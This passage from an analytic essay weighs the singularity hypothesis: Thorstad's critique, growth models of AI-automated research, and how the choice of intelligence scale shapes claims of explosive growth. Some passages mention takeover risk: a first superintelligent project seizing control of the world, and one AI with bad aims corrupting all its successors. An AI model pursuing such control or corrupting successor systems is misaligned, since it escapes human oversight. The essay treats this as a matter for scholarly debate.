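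Thorstad's criticism therefore depends mainly on his other point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If intelligence has risen in equal steps while the effort per step has multiplied, recalcitrance has increased, and the model doesn't even produce exponential growth.

### Bostrom's other reasons for low recalcitrance

Bostrom also describes several ways a machine near the human level might be easy to improve. Programmers could simplify the first computer emulation of a brain or copy the brains of more people. A system that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but at enormous speed, could absorb the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project could buy more computers. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and it has helped us only to a limited degree.

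Bostrom also suggests that one missing insight might take a system from below human level to far above it, or that a system's general reasoning might suddenly overtake its specialised skills. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without evidence that it will happen.

A commenter in an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, similarly objects that stocks of unused hardware and unread text provide one-off gains and have probably been used up already. A one-off gain can't by itself produce hyperbolic growth, but it can make growth much faster. If recalcitrance dropped to a tenth of its old value and then stayed constant, the 13.5 years in the table would shrink to about 16 months. An exponential rise would then be faster than Bostrom's hyperbolic one. To rule this out, Thorstad needs his evidence that improvements keep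 getting harder.

Defenders of Bostrom say his equations were never meant as forecasts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis accused him of assuming that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, published a reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply calls the equations a toy model and quotes Bostrom's remark that they are "intended for illustration only".

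This is a fair defence of Bostrom, who also says he can't exclude a slow rise. But if the model is only an illustration, its 18-month figure is not evidence that an explosion would be quick. Bostrom uses it to claim only that strong feedback tends to speed up the rise. Thorstad could accept that and still expect the rise to be slow.

### What follows if Thorstad is right

If the hypothesis were true by definition, no fact about chips or drug research could make it less credible. Whether or not Thorstad has weighed the facts well, his argument makes sense only if the hypothesis is a claim about the world. A critic could try to show that AI research isn't getting much harder, or that machines add to the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. In his Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad acknowledges that other researchers have built rival models, though he says people more often respond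 by weakening the hypothesis.

His evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from industries in which people did the research, so it gives a reason to expect diminishing returns when machines improve machines, but it doesn't measure those returns. It supports his milder conclusion, that the hypothesis lacks evidence, better than it supports the view that the hypothesis is false.

Whether the hypothesis is well supported also matters in practice. Bostrom argues that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain control of the world, because a fast rise would leave its rivals no time to catch up. If the rise is slow, other projects and governments have time to react. Thorstad concludes that people who expect a catastrophe from AI then need a different argument, and he discusses several attempts to provide one.

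### A shorter or smaller rise

One reader of the *Summary* asked why the growth has to be "sustained", since a few days of explosion might be enough. Someone replied in the same thread that the word comes from the claim about a break in history. They argued that world population grew impressively between 1800 and 2000, but that this was nothing like crossing the edge of a black hole. They added that one or two sudden leaps could make sustained growth unnecessary, but that this would mean abandoning the idea of recursive self-improvement. The reader answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate. On that view, machines might need to become only somewhat more intelligent than us.

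Most of Thorstad's reasons are weaker when applied to such a rise. The table compares a tenfold gain with a thousandfold gain, using assumptions I chose only for illustration.

| Obstacle | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10 per cent gain in intelligence takes 5 per cent more research than the last | The final gain takes about 3 times as much research as the first | The final gain takes about 34 times as much |
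| Some of the research work can't be speeded up | Research can become ten times faster if this work is at most 10 per cent of the original time | Research can become a thousand times faster only if it is at most 0.1 per cent |
| Intelligence rises with the square root of computing power | 100 times as much computing power | A million times as much |

Thorstad accepts part of this. He says diminishing research productivity may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Physical limits on computation are also unlikely to stop a small rise in intelligence if they lie far above the human level, although shortages of chips or electricity could still delay it.

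A claim that predicts less growth also needs less evidence, because it rules out fewer possible futures. But this depends on how quickly the growth has to happen. A tenfold rise over twenty years would be much less surprising than a tenfold rise in a week, and even a small rise, if it were very fast, would require every slow step in research to speed up. The bottleneck argument therefore still mostly applies to a rise that takes days, even if machines end up only a little more intelligent than humans.

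## The view that a weaker hypothesis survives without sustained exponential growth

Thorstad may be right that nobody has shown that machine intelligence will keep growing through several orders of magnitude. But the reader who asked why the growth has to be sustained thought the hypothesis could do without it. In the comments on the *Summary*, this reader asked whether we wouldn't have crossed the event horizon anyway if machines overtook humans and then improved exponentially for another 200 years, and where on such a curve the event horizon would be.

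An exponential curve has no special point, so the event horizon would have to be the human level of intelligence or some distance beyond it. Machines could get there with or without a rising growth rate.

### Accelerated and accelerating growth

A related argument took place in the comments on another digest of the paper, Harris's *summary against the singularity hypothesis*. One commenter wrote that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Even on weaker assumptions, the commenter added, growth could be up to ten times as fast as in today's leading economies. Someone defending the paper replied that this confuses accelerated growth, whose rate has jumped to a higher level, with accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. A tenfold jump is accelerated growth, while the singularity hypothesis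 predicts accelerating growth.

The distinction is sound if "rate" means the relative rate, as it does here. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a fixed tenfold speed-up multiplies k by ten and leaves r unchanged, so whatever would have happened in ten years now happens in one. If capability doubled every two years before the speed-up, it grew 32-fold per decade, and afterwards it grows 32-fold per year. Growth is exponential both before and after, so on a chart with a logarithmic scale the line becomes steeper but stays straight.

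The same holds for progress that is slowing down. In the earlier example with r at 0.5, the first three doublings took 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. If progress is ten times faster, they take about 10, 14 and 20 months. Each doubling still takes longer than the last, but capability rises eightfold in under four years instead of almost 37.

Accelerating growth can be much slower than exponential growth at a higher rate. With r at 1.1 and k at 0.1, growth is hyperbolic, and a thousandfold rise takes 50 years. Exponential growth with k at 1, ten times the earlier value, takes seven. The hyperbola overtakes the exponential less than two days before the end of year 100, when both have passed 10^43 times their starting level. No real machine will get near that level. One can therefore still assume fast growth without assuming acceleration.

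The two kinds of growth are also harder to distinguish than the exchange suggests. The growth rate has to rise to reach a higher level, so accelerated growth begins with a period of accelerating growth. The disagreement is about how long that period lasts.

The person defending the paper also denied that economic growth has been accelerating for most of history, and suggested that economies have instead moved from slower growth modes to faster ones. This concession helps the weaker hypothesis, because if economies have shifted into a faster mode before, AI might cause the next shift even if growth doesn't accelerate within any mode. The precedent is weaker evidence about timing, because the earlier shifts took at least decades.

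### A weak and a strong hypothesis

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argue for a weaker version of the hypothesis. In both the strong and weak versions, a period of rapid technological progress follows once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The weak version requires milder assumptions about growth than the strong version, which relies on the demanding kind that Thorstad attacks.

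They argue that the weak hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, that the arguments for it are "considerably more forceful", and that the objections to it are much less compelling. To defend the strong hypothesis, they cite evidence about progress in machine learning and build a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

The weak hypothesis rules out fewer futures than the strong one, so it is at least as probable, but that doesn't make it likely. The better argument for it is that most of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt are weaker if growth doesn't have to continue for long, though his point about bottlenecks remains just as strong.

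The starting point also needs more care, because AI systems have been able to contribute to AI research for some time. Forethought cites a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. If the starting point is 2016, a defender could point to the rapid progress since then and declare the weak hypothesis confirmed. That test is too easy to pass, so the hypothesis becomes interesting only if someone specifies how large AI's contribution must be and how much progress must then speed up.

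The labels also cause trouble because other people use them differently. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls a singularity weak if machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and strong if it approaches infinity in a finite time. A weak singularity in this sense could happen at any speed. The paper recommends the strong definition because infinity is beyond every threshold, so nobody has to agree on where the threshold is. This removes the ambiguity, but the strong claim is also the hardest to believe.

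In his interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad describes yet another version, a "weak singularity hypothesis" on which AI keeps improving until it reaches AGI, without accelerating or going orders of magnitude beyond the best humans. He doesn't object to people making this claim, but he calls it "an entirely different claim". He says everyone agreed until very recently on the definition in the 2012 collection by Eden and colleagues, and he complains that people now use the word "weak" to back out of what they said. As evidence, he says these people cite nobody for their new definition.

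He is right that the 2012 definition requires acceleration, but earlier defenders varied more than he suggests. In 2010 Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI and needed only a limited number of generations. Loosemore and Goertzel were willing to call a century-long climb an explosion of sorts. The charge of backing out also doesn't fit *Rebooting the Singularity*, since half of that paper defends strong growth. The two sides therefore disagree about strong growth itself, whatever definition they use.

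Thorstad has a stronger point about consequences. He says that effective altruism and similar movements have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, because of arguments about existential risk from AI, and he counts the singularity hypothesis among the most influential of these. Someone who gave money because they expected a thousandfold explosion can't switch to the weak hypothesis when challenged without asking whether it would also have justified the gift.

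### The model and the returns to AI research

The model in *Rebooting the Singularity* belongs to a family that economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. In these models research produces technological progress, but new ideas get harder to find. Forethought gives the central equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many people working at once get in each other's way and produce less than twice as much. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the versions about AI, A is how efficiently AI systems use computing power.

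If L stays fixed, A can't grow even exponentially. But once AI systems do the research, L depends on A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson write γ (gamma) for how the number of AI researchers scales with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. At their default value of 1, twice the effective compute gives twice as many researchers. If the stock of chips is fixed, L is then proportional to A^γ, and the equation becomes:

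dA/dt = kA^(1 + γλ − β)

This is the familiar equation with r = 1 + γλ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if γλ > β, or equivalently if γ(λ/β) > 1.

If research labour doubles at regular intervals, λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles in each interval once growth is steady. Researchers can estimate this ratio from the history of a field. They often call it r too, but it is different from the exponent r used here. When γ is 1, one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.

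Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took some of their estimates from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and their first draft contained mistakes. It gave 1.51 for linear programming, but a commenter on the EA Forum read the central estimate in Erdil's table as 1.077. The draft also started a 90 per cent confidence interval at 0.082 instead of 0.82.

Kirk-Giannini accepted the second correction. He said he had meant to use the table's "naive" estimates throughout, which seems to account for the 1.51. He trusts them more because they depend less on the choice of model. But he had copied another figure, 1.58, from the more complex estimates, and the naive value was 1.66. The commenter had also asked whether numbers from Erdil's model, which has extra terms, could be used in a different model. Kirk-Giannini answered that only the complex estimates use those terms.

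Both corrections raise the numbers, so they slightly help the paper's case. The choice between naive and complex estimates matters more. The table shows how large γ must be for hyperbolic growth at each value, and what that means if effective compute rises a hundredfold.

| Value of λ/β | γ must exceed | A hundredfold rise in effective compute must multiply research labour by more than |
|---|---|---|
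| 0.82 (lower end of the corrected interval) | 1.22 | 275 |
| 1.077 (linear programming, as the commenter read it) | 0.93 | 72 |
| 1.51 (linear programming, in the draft) | 0.66 | 21 |
| 1.66 (the corrected naive estimate) | 0.60 | 16 |
| 2.42 (upper end of the interval) | 0.41 | 7 |

With γ at 1, every row except the top one gives hyperbolic growth. If each AI researcher is even slightly less useful when there are many of them, the second row may not give it either. The interval spans the threshold, so it doesn't settle the matter. The measurements also come from human research in particular fields, and the commenter doubted that AI researchers would have the same β. Still, the strong hypothesis now depends on a number that people can estimate, and Chalmers had no such number for his proportionality thesis.

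Ord makes a different criticism of models of this kind in the Forethought paper. Because A measures efficiency, rapid growth in A produces vastly more AI workers but not more intelligent ones. He calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI workers could also research how to make themselves more intelligent. That seems fair, but the model still falls short of the claim Thorstad targets, because a million tireless human-level researchers would transform science without any of them being orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

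A later model extends the feedback loop to the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. The paper derives a condition for super-exponential growth and finds that these two loops can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A low γ in AI research alone would therefore weaken the strong hypothesis without refuting it, because feedback from the rest of the economy could also drive growth, though probably more slowly.

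### Whether copies add up

Much depends on γ, and the same commenter objected to setting it at 1. Doubling ChatGPT's thinking time or training doesn't make its results twice as good. Accuracy rises linearly only when computing power rises exponentially. Two copies of an AI system are also identical, whereas two human researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds.

Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy on one task is the wrong comparison, because copies would work on many tasks in parallel. In a thought experiment, he asked whether a laboratory that could duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher, would get more from n copies of her or from hiring n more engineers. The copies would start with the same ideas, but like other engineers they could retrain and think of new ones. The hires would come from a limited pool of talent, so their average ability would fall as the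 laboratory took on more.

The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but argued that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" in which everyone shared her blind spots. Science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, the commenter said, and five copies of ChatGPT won't suggest research ideas that are five times as good. The commenter suspected Kirk-Giannini of assuming that AI systems will at some point stop behaving like language models and start behaving like a little person in the computer.

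Kirk-Giannini's example doesn't show that γ is 1. It suggests that copies of an excellent researcher may be no worse than a series of ever weaker recruits. But for γ to be 1, the thousandth Ava has to add as much research labour as the second. She could add much less than that and still add more than the thousandth recruit.

The commenter's example also has a gap, because a laboratory wouldn't have to keep its Avas identical. It could give them different training and different problems, or tell some of them to criticize the others' work. Researchers could test whether this would produce real disagreement or only the appearance of it by giving the same research problems to teams of copies and to mixed teams of the same size, and comparing how output changes as the teams grow.

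Part of this dispute is about which parameter should account for duplicated effort, which the model already represents with λ. If copies overlap more than people do, one economist might lower γ and another might lower λ, but the forecast would be the same because only the product γλ appears in the exponent. We can't learn the size of that loss from a definition, though. Kirk-Giannini comes close to relying on one when he grants that γ = 1 is not strictly "a conceptual truth" but feels confident that it is about right, given the flexibility "we are assuming" in a human-level digital researcher. If flexibility is part of what "human-level" means, then γ near 1 is easier to defend for any system that qualifies, but it is harder to show that a real system qualifies.

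### A ladder of claims

The phrase "intelligence explosion" covers several claims about growth. Here they are in order of strength, with "rate" again meaning the relative rate.

| Claim | Is it trivial? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems help with AI research | Yes, by now | AI research would go just as fast without the AI tools |
| Automation speeds up progress by a fixed factor, such as ten | Not at ten, but almost at 1.1 | AI systems take over the research, and progress never gets close to ten times its old rate |
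| The rate keeps rising for a time after AI systems take over the research | Only if "a time" can be very short | After the takeover, doublings of capability take as long as before, or longer |
| The rate keeps rising while capability grows a thousandfold or more | No | Doublings stop getting shorter well before that |
| Growth is singular | No, and it is false if it means that a real machine becomes infinitely capable | The time needed to go round the loop can't shrink towards zero |

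None of these claims is true by definition. The first is trivial now only because everyone can see AI systems writing code, and it would have been a bold prediction when Good wrote in 1965.

Nobody can test for a fixed speed-up without specifying its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes close to doing so when it describes a century of technological progress over just a few years. If that means four years, progress must be 25 times faster on average. One of the commenters under Harris's summary instead proposed a threshold for the economy, growth of more than tenfold in a decade, chosen as modest for a singularity prediction but extreme by ordinary standards. Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26 per cent a year, far faster than any leading economy has grown.

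The claim that the rate is rising requires evidence that doubling times are getting shorter, and a string of new records isn't enough. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says of AI benchmarks that capabilities in the areas people measure "aren't accelerating, they're continuing", while AI's abilities spread into new areas. Amodei's essay of September 2026 says that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The two may be describing different periods, but the claim of a rising rate requires Amodei's observation to be correct and to remain correct for several more doublings.

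The claim about a thousandfold rise is close to the one Thorstad attacks, and it can be true without a dramatic speedup. With r at 1.1, the growth rate keeps rising until the gain reaches a thousandfold, but by then doublings are only about half as long as at the start. Anyone who defends this claim because they expect a sudden break in history also has to say how fast growth would be.

Singular growth has the most exact condition. Ord's theorem in the Forethought paper shows that growth in steps, one per pass through the loop, is singular only if the gains add up without limit while the generation times add up to a finite total. If a pass can never take less than a day, only 365 generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large each gain is. Singular growth therefore requires generation times to fall quickly towards zero. Since every real loop takes some minimum time,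 singular growth fails as a literal forecast, and a singular model could fit only the part of the rise in which generation times were still falling.

One can accept a thousandfold rise at an ever higher rate and still deny singular growth. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A log A, which gives doubly exponential growth. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 2,000 after about two years and five months. After five years A has 45 digits, but it never becomes infinite.

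### Too strong to believe or too weak to matter

A critic can use this ladder to argue that defenders of the hypothesis must choose between believable claims near the bottom that give little cause for concern and claims near the top that would matter enormously but have poor evidence. Thorstad does not put it quite like this, but his complaint about the word "weak" suggests a similar objection. One of the commenters under Harris's summary supplied the other half of the argument, doubting that even tenfold economic growth would bring a significant chance of extinction, since a further argument is needed to show that AI could overpower people.

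The dilemma works only if no intermediate hypothesis is both credible and important. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, defends one. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable", but calls it credible that self-improvement could produce "safety-relevant changes" in AI systems within a short time. Safety-relevant changes are important by definition, so the argument still has to show that modest growth would produce them.

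Ord gives several reasons why self-improving AI might be dangerous, and most of them apply even if the speed-up is fixed. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, careful thinking inside companies and society's understanding. Each released model would be a larger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. The gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind would also grow.

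The last of these can be put into numbers. If capability doubles every two years, a company with a three-month lead is about 9 per cent ahead. If both companies speed up tenfold and the lead is still three months, the leader's systems are 2.4 times as capable as the rival's. Growth is still exponential, and r is still 1. Another of Ord's worries, that a single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors, requires people to leave the work to the AI but doesn't require any speed-up.

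This answers the objection that a weaker claim couldn't matter, provided that the speed-up is large and lasts. Progress at ten times the old rate for a month produces ten months of ordinary progress, and most people outside the field might not notice. Over five years, the same rate produces fifty years of progress. A twofold speed-up, roughly what METR reported for Anthropic in November 2026, produces only ten years of progress in that time. The dilemma is a fair challenge to a defender who says only that progress will be "rapid", because that doesn't specify which of these outcomes to expect.

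The extinction objection is also partly right. We can't infer from a faster rate what AI systems will want or whether people can control them, so a speed-up alone doesn't establish that anyone will die. Singular growth doesn't establish it either, because a machine a thousand times more intelligent than we are could still be docile, as Good required of his "last invention". No claim on the ladder includes an argument about control, so the lack of one is no special reason to dismiss the weaker claims.

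A tenfold speed-up in AI research is possible only if the slow steps take no more than a tenth of the original time. Training runs, experiments and deliveries of new chips might easily take more than that. A defender of the weaker hypothesis doesn't need an exponent above 1 but still has to show that the slow steps are that small a part of the research.

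## Whether the claim depends on the scale used to measure intelligence

A thousandfold rise, a doubling time and an exponent above 1 all require a numerical measure of machine intelligence. People disagree about what it should measure, and even those who agree may use different scales. The same progress can then look explosive on one scale and steady on another.

### What observers would notice

Whether observers would notice an intelligence explosion can depend on where they are. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants can't detect the change from anything inside the simulation. They can detect it only by looking at the outside world, which seems to slow down.

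People outside see the inhabitants speed up until nobody can follow them. For a while the outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Hutter adds that the inhabitants have good reasons to compress their data, and that perfectly compressed data look like random noise. The outsiders may end up seeing a strange physical process that they no longer connect with intelligence. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody on either side experiences one, and concludes that an explosion might be unobservable.

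The result depends on what gets faster. If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much they can infer from little information. If only the surroundings speed up, the minds get more information per decision and less time to use it. If the computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, each mind's intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole may or may not become more intelligent, since Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality.

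The uniform speed-up is the most puzzling of these cases, but also the least like the one Good described. Machines that design machines still depend on chip factories and experiments that run at their usual speed. People outside can also set the machines problems, and can find out that a new chip is faster without following its designer's thoughts. Hutter allows that outsiders might observe a rise in intelligence up to a certain point. His argument is a good reason to think that nobody could watch intelligence become infinite, but it does little to show that nobody could notice machines overtaking us.

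### One machine under several definitions

Suppose a company runs one of its AI systems on a hundred times as many chips, and the system then solves harder problems. Whether it has become more intelligent depends on the definition. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so by their definition the system is more intelligent if it now achieves more of them.

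Muehlhauser and Salamon follow Yudkowsky in defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. They use "optimization power" to mean how well an agent steers the world towards what it prefers, whereas Bostrom's equation uses it to mean design effort. By their definition, the system has become more intelligent only if its optimization power has risen more than a hundredfold. Machines could therefore take over every laboratory on Earth by using more chips each year without becoming more intelligent in this sense.

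Chollet proposed a third definition in 2019, which Thorstad mentions as one way to quantify intelligence. It measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen. By this measure, a system that learns a skill from ten examples is more intelligent than one that needs ten million to reach the same level. Extra chips may make a system more skilful without making it learn more efficiently. Ord counts conflating intelligence with capability among the common mistakes in AGI forecasts, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

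Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but techne has improved considerably. They also argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, and that if machines overtake us in techne, the transition is therefore likely to be "prolonged rather than explosive".

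The reasoning seems to be that machines would pass the least capable people long before they passed the most capable. But machines would take a long time to cross a wide range of ability only if they improved slowly, and the dispute is about how fast they will improve. The distinction between intelligence and techne is more useful than this inference. A self-improving loop needs the ability to design machines, and a designer with good tools is better at this than an equally intelligent designer without them. Improvements in techne could therefore sustain the loop even if no single machine became more intelligent.

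### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects the search for a single measure of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he considers how to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says nobody has evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects a great variety of artificial minds that think differently from us, none of which does everything better.

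Anyone who combines several abilities into one number has to decide how much each counts, and this choice can change the shape of the growth. Suppose a system scores 10 in programming and 10 in writing. Its programming score doubles every year and its writing score never improves. The average goes from 10 to 15, 25 and 45, so it grows by 50 per cent, then 67, then 80. The average's growth rate rises each year, although the growth rate of each ability stays constant.

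A machine that beat every human at every ability would score higher than any human, however those abilities were weighted. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so his definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Kelly doubts that anyone could build such a machine, because he thinks engineers always have to trade one quality against another, but that is a claim about engineering and could turn out to be wrong. Good would still need a scale to say how far ahead of us the machines would get, or at what rate.

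Kelly also says there is "zero evidence" that intelligence is increasing exponentially by any measure, and that AI systems aren't getting twice as smart even every ten years. This fits badly with his first objection, since nobody can know whether intelligence has doubled without a scale to measure it. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so people can expect to add levels at a steady pace. Kelly takes this to mean that only the effort is exploding. But if each level made a system ten times as good at something, that ability would grow exponentially as levels were added at a steady pace.

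### Steady and exponential progress in chess

Chess is a useful example because it has a precise scale for skill. Princeton CITP calls the Elo rating the natural measure of playing skill and explains that a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time. Those are odds of about 1.78 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, so a 400-point lead gives odds of about 10 to 1.

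Ord points out in the Forethought paper that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, with the numbers adjusted to match an older ranking system. That quantity is the strength that the Bradley-Terry model gives every player, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths.

The table follows a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. It ignores draws.

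| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64 per cent |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76 per cent |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 per cent |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0 per cent |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 per cent |

The columns all describe the same program playing the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially at 78 per cent a year, and the chance of winning flattens out.

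CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports an objection from some readers of the Princeton post that linear improvements in Elo are really exponential improvements in quality. The last post in the series, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, concludes that measuring intelligence numerically to support claims of exponential growth is "fraught with complexity". Equal gaps in Elo mean equal chances of winning, but the scale's zero is arbitrary. A rise from 2,000 to 2,100 is 5 per cent, but adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would make the same improvement 3.3 per cent without changing any prediction. A percentage growth rate is therefore meaningful for the odds of winning but not for Elo ratings.

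This undermines part of Thorstad's case. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. In chess and Go, that is true of Elo ratings but not of the odds of winning. If computing power grows by 60 per cent a year, the historical rate that Princeton CITP gives, the odds of winning for a program that gains 100 Elo points a year grow faster than its computing power. Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and the odds of winning are such a measure.

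He also thought it implausible that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. But modest progress can produce a multiple that large if the scale is exponential. A program that gained 60 Elo points a year for fifty years would multiply its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 32 million.

A weaker form of Thorstad's conclusion still holds. Protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling have their own measures, and nobody can assume that these are logarithms of something else just because Elo is. Thorstad also asks defenders to explain what the intelligence they measure can do. A program whose odds of winning at chess have improved 32-million-fold may be no better at designing chips. Measuring by odds gives defenders an exponential curve, but no reason to think that the improvement it shows helps to design better machines.

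Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem. Suppose machines have ratings for overall intelligence that work like Elo, and each machine can design one rated up to 100 points above itself. A machine rated 2,000 can then design one rated 2,100, which can design one rated 2,200. Measured by strength, the second designer is 1.78 times as strong as the first, and its best design is 1.78 times as strong as the first's best design, so the gain in design ability is exactly proportionate and the thesis is true. Measured by rating, the second designer is 5 per cent better but its best design is only 4.8 per cent better, so the thesis is false. Since the machines are the same in both cases, the thesis has no definite truth value until someone chooses a scale.

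A small gain on either scale can also have a large effect. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the idea that diminishing returns to computing will keep AI weak. It argues that critics ignore the nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent wins only 64 per cent of single games, but more than 99 per cent of 101-game matches without draws.

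### What survives a change of scale

Ord calls the general problem measure-dependence. The choice of scale can even determine whether a trend appears to speed up or slow down. For example, if a score rises as the tenth power of time, its yearly gains grow, but the yearly gains in its logarithm shrink. Researchers seldom discuss which scale is more natural, and Ord is not sure that there is always an answer.

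A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, discussing the progress of Go programs, complains that people can always find, after the fact, some measure, group or period for which progress is roughly a straight line. This is true of the choice of scale, because we can rate each system by the date when AI first reached its level, which makes progress a straight line by definition. A forecast about the shape of growth is therefore worth little unless the forecaster chooses the scale in advance.

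But some claims don't depend on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, because if a number eventually passes every limit, so does its logarithm. If growth is singular on one scale, meaning that it becomes infinite on a certain date, it is therefore singular on the same date on every similar scale.

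Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with t in years, so it becomes infinite after exactly one year. Nine hours before the end of that year, A has reached roughly 1,000, but its natural logarithm is only about 6.9. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the rise looks mild until very late. The logarithm, B, obeys a different equation, dB/dt = e^B, but becomes infinite at the same moment as A.

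Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. If A grows doubly exponentially, as with dA/dt = A log A, then log A grows exponentially and log log A grows linearly.

Changing the scale can also make growth look faster. In Princeton CITP's model of diminishing returns, intelligence after time T grows like T log T. If "intelligence" in that model is a logarithmic rating like Elo, the underlying strength grows like T to the power T, which eventually overtakes any exponential. Measured by underlying strength, a model meant to show that no explosion would occur then gives super-exponential growth, though strength doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

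Ord's result therefore shows that singular growth is independent of scale across similar measures, but this is the hardest claim to believe because it would require the generation time to shrink to zero. The more plausible claim, that the growth rate keeps rising, can be true on one scale and false on another.

### Infinity without unlimited intelligence

Two measures are not similar if one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Hutter gives an example from chess, a game for which a perfect strategy exists. Suppose perfect play has the value 1 and the best program has intelligence t at time t, so it improves steadily until it reaches 1 and stops. Its intelligence could also be measured by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original value. This gives 10 when I is 0.9, 1,000 when I is 0.999, and infinity at perfect play. The same program's growth is linear on the first scale, with r at 0, and hyperbolic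 on the second, with r at 2.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because perfect play seems a thousand times better than play that scores 0.001, not infinitely better. He admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous. These arguments matter to him because his own measure of general intelligence also has a ceiling. It scores every agent between 0 and 1 by averaging the agent's expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simple ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it.

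At face value, an explosion is impossible on this measure because scores have a maximum. But Hutter points out that humans may score so low that a climb towards the top would look like an explosion to us, and that near the top a tiny difference in score might decide which agent prevails. He doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out. We can't infer from the existence of a maximum how much more a machine near it could do than a human.

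Ord borrows a distinction from physics for cases like the transformed chess scale. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole that contained a singularity at the event horizon. Decades later, physicists established that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came only from the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre is called essential because it remains in any coordinates.

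Mean time between failures, a measure of reliability that engineers use, can produce a coordinate singularity. If a system gets a fraction p of its tasks right, it fails on average once in every 1/(1 − p) tasks, which is the same formula as Hutter's. Suppose its reliability starts at 50 per cent and rises by 10 percentage points a year. It fails once in 2 tasks at the start, once in 5 after three years, once in 10 after four years, and never after five. The time between failures is then infinite simply because the system gets every task right. Critics who dismiss a singularity because nothing physical can become infinite would therefore be mistaken about a measure like this.

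The same could happen with broader measures. Ord suggests that even a system with unlimited effective compute might not excel at every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might stop improving where no such check exists. Machines could then still be worse than people at some tasks after a singularity in efficiency.

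### METR's time horizon

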